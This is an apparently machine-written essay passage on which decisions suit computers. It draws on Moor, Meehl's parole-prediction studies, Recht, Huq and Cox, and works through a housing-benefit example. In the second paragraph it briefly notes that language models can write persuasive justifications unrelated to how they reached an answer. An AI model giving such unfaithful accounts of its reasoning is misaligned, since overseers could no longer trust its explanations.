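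The evidence needed to judge a decision-maker's competence depends on how clear the standard of success is. Someone who bets on horses builds up a record of wins and losses, so it hardly matters whether they can explain their choices. Nobody can count a professor's "correct" grades, so anyone judging the professor's competence has to look at the reasons for each grade. Both kinds of evidence were available for MYCIN, a medical program that advised on infections. Experts accepted 75% of its recommended therapies in an early test, and doctors could call up the reasons for its advice.

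The reasons a computer gives for its advice are weaker evidence now than they were in 1979. MYCIN's explanations came from the same rules that produced its advice, but a language model can write a persuasive justification that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, whom Moor quotes, thought computers should not make some decisions, whatever the evidence. He granted that they might sometimes reach correct judicial or psychiatric decisions, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". In his view, computers are outsiders to human life, and these decisions need judgement that calculation cannot supply.

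Moor answered that an outsider can be competent if well informed. A foreign doctor may treat patients better than anyone local, and a computer that has never had an infection may be good at choosing antibiotics. A computer might even support its rulings with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice.

Showing that outsiders can be competent does not answer Weizenbaum's objection, because he had already allowed that the computer might be right. A defendant could want a judge who understands what prison is like for a person, even if a computer would pass the same sentence, and no test of accuracy can show that this wish is mistaken.

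Moor did set a limit of his own, after rejecting three simpler ones:

- *Computers should never make decisions that people want to make.* People might enjoy making some medical decisions, but they should give them up if a computer would save many more lives.
- *Computers should never make decisions that people make better.* Some work is so dangerous or boring that sparing people from it is worth a loss of competence.
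- *Computers should never make decisions that people cannot override.* If accidents soared whenever people overrode self-driving cars, there would be a strong case for removing the override.

He still held that computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or the priorities among them, because we have nothing further to judge those by. He thought this would rule out very little, since people rarely change their basic goals. But priorities also come up in ordinary decisions. Choosing the threshold for a bail tool means weighing a defendant's liberty against other people's safety, so a computer that chose its own threshold would be setting a priority between two basic values.

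He also insisted that people remain responsible for asking what a computer is competent to do, how that competence has been demonstrated, and why using a computer serves their goals better than using a person. He imagined a company announcing that a computer had decided to lay off 20% of its staff, when the computer had only listed the 20% with the least seniority.

### The statistical case

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected evidence of the kind Moor wanted. His *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared how well experts and formulas predict when both have the same data and there are only a few possible outcomes. He concluded that formulas are almost never worse and often better.

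The earliest study he found was by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who worked with the parole board in Illinois in the 1920s. According to Recht, Burgess chose 21 factors, such as whether a prisoner had ever held a job, scored each one 0 or 1 and added them up. One of the 68 men who scored at least 16 committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 who scored below 5.

Burgess also compared his method's predictions with those of two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men to see how often each type of prediction was right.

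| Prediction | First psychiatrist | Second psychiatrist | Burgess's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will keep to parole | 85% | 80% | 86% |
| Will violate parole | 30% | 51% | 51% |

The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the score gave a prediction for everyone.

Later reviews found the same pattern. In a meta-analysis of 136 predictions by William Grove and colleagues, formulas were clearly more accurate in 46%, roughly equal in 48% and clearly less accurate in under 6%. In another, of 48 predictions, by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues, formulas were more accurate in 52% and clinicians in 10%. But the advantage is usually modest. *The use of algorithms in society* (2024), a paper by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that Conversable Economist summarises, reports that in the median study formulas were right 73% of the time and clinicians 68%.

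Sunstein's explanation is that algorithms can avoid both bias and "noise", meaning inconsistency between similar cases. Noise alone can make predictions less accurate. Suppose 70% of a group of similar prisoners will comply with their parole, and a psychiatrist knows this but can't tell which ones. If the psychiatrist predicts success for a random 70% of them, the predictions will be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. A formula that uses the same knowledge but predicts success for everyone in the group will be right 70% of the time.

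*Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) applies this reasoning to government. Officials get tired, forget things and favour evidence that fits what they already believe, and groups of officials can make these faults worse. Decisions on US disability benefits differ markedly between officials, whereas a single national algorithm could treat similar claims alike.

By some estimates, algorithms could cut jailing before trial by up to 42% without increasing crime, or help environmental regulators find up to 600% more polluters. These estimates assume that officials always follow the algorithm's choices, which judges often don't.

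Coglianese and Lai argue that an agency should consider automating a decision only if it has adequate money and expertise, a goal precise enough to state mathematically, plenty of relevant data, and cases that resemble those in the data. It should then compare the computer with its existing staff, not with perfection. A postal service might accept a few more sorting errors in return for much lower costs, but a regulator shouldn't accept more errors to save money when checking oil rigs for safety risks.

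Some decisions may not suit a computer even when there is plenty of data. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Sunstein discusses, 160 teams used years of detailed records on thousands of families to predict how each family would be doing when its child turned 15. For single events, such as a parent losing a job, even the best predictions were only slightly better than chance. The teams' predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes. An office that automated decisions based on such predictions would be consistent but often wrong.

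### Is the comparison fair?

Recht accepts Meehl's results but argues that they follow almost by definition from the way he set up the comparison. Suppose we sort people into groups with identical data. In one group, a share q will keep to their parole (outcome 1) and the rest will not (outcome 0). If S(p, y) is the penalty for predicting p when the outcome is y, the average penalty in that group is:

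q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)

The comparison allows only the data that define the group, so the best prediction for each member depends only on q and the penalty. If the penalty is 1 point for every wrong answer, the best prediction for everyone is the more common outcome. If predictions are probabilities and the penalty is the squared error, (p − y)², the best prediction is q itself. With q = 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for predicting 0.7 and 0.30 for predicting 1.

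Experts object that they notice things a formula leaves out. Meehl gave the example of a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. He agreed that a clinician might spot this, but said we should then count how often the clinician's hunches are right. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", because the choice of measure determines which procedure is best. If everyone agrees to judge decisions by their average success, a statistical rule will be hard to beat.

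However, his proof is about the best possible rule, which someone could work out only after seeing the outcomes. It doesn't guarantee that a sum of 21 zeros and ones will match a psychiatrist. Meehl's evidence is still informative because such crude formulas did so well.

Recht's more important point is that before the comparison can start, someone must turn each person into machine-readable data and reduce the possible outcomes to a short list. His 2026 book, *The Irrational Decision*, develops this into a test for suitable problems. According to Kun's (2026) review, success must be unambiguous, measurable and stable over time, and the people concerned must agree that a mathematical solution is good enough. Someone must also be able to express the problem as optimisation, a search for the best value of some quantity.

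Designing computer chips passes this test. Programmable Mutter's *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them*, a review by a friend of Recht's, contrasts it with the choice facing a town that can afford a playground or a fire station but not both. Residents who disagree about which matters more have no common quantity to maximise. The review also says there is no satisfactory way to know whether machine learning will solve a problem without trying it. This puts Recht fairly close to Moor, at least on problems with a measurable aim.

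People rarely agree fully on anything a government does. Many residents may think the housing formula too mean or too generous, but accept that the legislature had the right to set it. That probably meets the requirement for agreement if a computer only applies the formula, but it is not enough for a computer to decide what counts as hardship if the legislature deliberately left that question open.

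### Formal rules or computers?

Kun largely agrees with Recht's test but objects that it has little to do with computers. Recht's examples of failure include medical risk assessments, rigid safety checklists and school closures during the COVID-19 pandemic, and people could have made all of these mistakes with pencil and paper. Burgess's parole score supports Kun's point, since anyone could add it up by hand.

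Recht's *The Quantification Trap* (2026), a newsletter post written after the review, partly answers this question. Officials have long reduced complicated situations to numbers, which people then treat as authoritative and use as targets. Recht argues that computers have spread this habit much faster and made it harder to notice, because devices now record people's behaviour constantly.

Kun is right that moving a bad rule from a computer to paper does not improve the rule itself. But a computer can greatly increase the damage such a rule does, as it did in Australia's Robodebt scheme. An office should therefore ask whether a decision suits any fixed rule and, separately, what would happen if a computer applied that rule to everyone.

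### Is there a right to a human decision?

Catherine Taylor of Arkansas was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only when a conscientious official looked into it. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes because of pressure from residents, and the people who took over found far fewer. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, uses both examples to ask whether people should have a general right to have a human decide their case.

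He concludes that they should not, after considering four possible grounds:

- *Accuracy.* On tasks that both can do, machines often make fewer errors overall than people.
- *Taking part and giving reasons.* People have an interest in explaining themselves, but Huq doubts that this justifies a general right to a human decision.
- *Individual treatment.* A program can use evidence about an individual, and human officials also rely on generalisations.
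- *Wider effects on society.* Audits and regulation can deal with concentrated power more directly than a right that each person has to claim alone.

Huq instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision that also respects privacy, equality and fair procedure. Coglianese restates this as a right to a better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it (*A Right to a Better Decision*, The Regulatory Review, 2024). Huq would still exclude machines from decisions that lack a measurable outcome or enough data, or that involve ethical judgement.

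Governments have been more sympathetic to the right he rejects. *The right to human decision* lists Canada, China, the European Union, the United States and the African Union among those that have endorsed some version of it. Article 22 is the best-known version.

A common reply to Huq is that people are entitled to reasons, which complex programs cannot give. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) limits this demand to decisions that need explaining. A driver filmed going through a red light needs only a short description of what happened, whereas someone who loses a benefit because of a complex probability calculation is owed a fuller explanation.

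Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, doubts that people explain their decisions more faithfully than computers do, even in court. A conscientious judge who is unsure which of two legal theories is correct may sensibly decide by considering what would happen if each were wrong. The written opinion then usually defends the result without revealing that reasoning. If we reject a computer because its explanation doesn't match how it decided, we can't assume that a judge would do better.

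But Cox also has a strong answer to Huq: a right to a better decision helps little when nobody is sure what "better" means. Designers normally choose the most plausible objective and build it in. Cox argues that this is irrational for two reasons, which the housing office's hardship clause can illustrate.

Suppose the office is 60% confident in a narrow reading of "hardship" and 40% confident in a broad one. In one family's case, paying and refusing are equally acceptable under the narrow reading, but the broad reading requires payment. Paying is the better choice because it is at least as good as refusing under either reading. A program built only on the narrow reading might still refuse.

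For a second family, the narrow reading makes payment a small mistake, with a cost of 1, while the broad reading makes refusal a serious wrong, with a cost of 10. The expected cost of paying is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and that of refusing is 0.4 × 10 = 4. The program would refuse because it follows the likelier reading and ignores how much is at stake if that reading is wrong. (This second calculation assumes that the office can compare costs across the two readings, which may be difficult.)

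Cox's argument applies to fixed objectives more than to computers. A designer could program these calculations, and a caseworker ordered to follow the narrow reading would make the same mistakes as the program. But someone must still choose the probabilities and decide how bad each outcome would be, and a caseworker who is free to think about these choices can revise them after meeting the family.

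Cox also points out that Huq's exception for ethical judgement looked safer in 2020 than it does now. Language models can write plausible judicial opinions, and some judges have experimented with them. If the exception rests only on what machines can't do, it will cover fewer decisions as they improve. Uncertainty about what the office ought to do is a firmer reason for the exception.

### The decision or the role?

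Some arguments about which decisions suit a computer concern the kind of decision, and others concern the computer's role in it. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that the computer only advises a caseworker, who makes the decision. If the argument becomes much weaker, it was about the computer's role.

| Argument | If the computer only advises | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, and Gorry and Scott Morton: routine decisions have a procedure | A novel decision still has none | The decision |
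| Meehl: formulas predict as well as experts or better | The formula is just as accurate, though people may ignore it | The decision |
| Recht: the aim must be measurable, stable and agreed | A score for a disputed aim is still questionable | The decision |
| Sunstein, and Coglianese and Lai: computers are consistent | Caseworkers may follow the same advice differently | The role |
| Weizenbaum: a computer should not judge people | A person still judges | The role |
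| Huq: people have no general right to a human decision | A person already decides | The role |

Cummings uses the kind of task to choose the computer's role, so her argument is about both. Moor's is too, because basic values are a kind of decision, while the power to override depends on the role. Cox's objection applies most strongly when the computer decides alone, but a program that only gives advice could still mislead a caseworker if it was built on one reading of the law and the caseworker didn't know about the other.

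Coglianese and Lai consider both the computer's role and the stakes of the decision when they predict which uses will cause controversy. A chatbot that resets office passwords can act alone without upsetting anyone, but a program that helps decide on valuable business permits may be challenged in court even if it only advises.

The office can also give a computer different roles for different outcomes of the same decision. It could let the program approve hardship payments in the clearest cases and send every other request to a caseworker, so that the program never refuses a request. Some families would probably receive money they shouldn't, and the office would need enough caseworkers to handle the remaining requests. But no family would be refused because a designer had picked the wrong meaning of "hardship".
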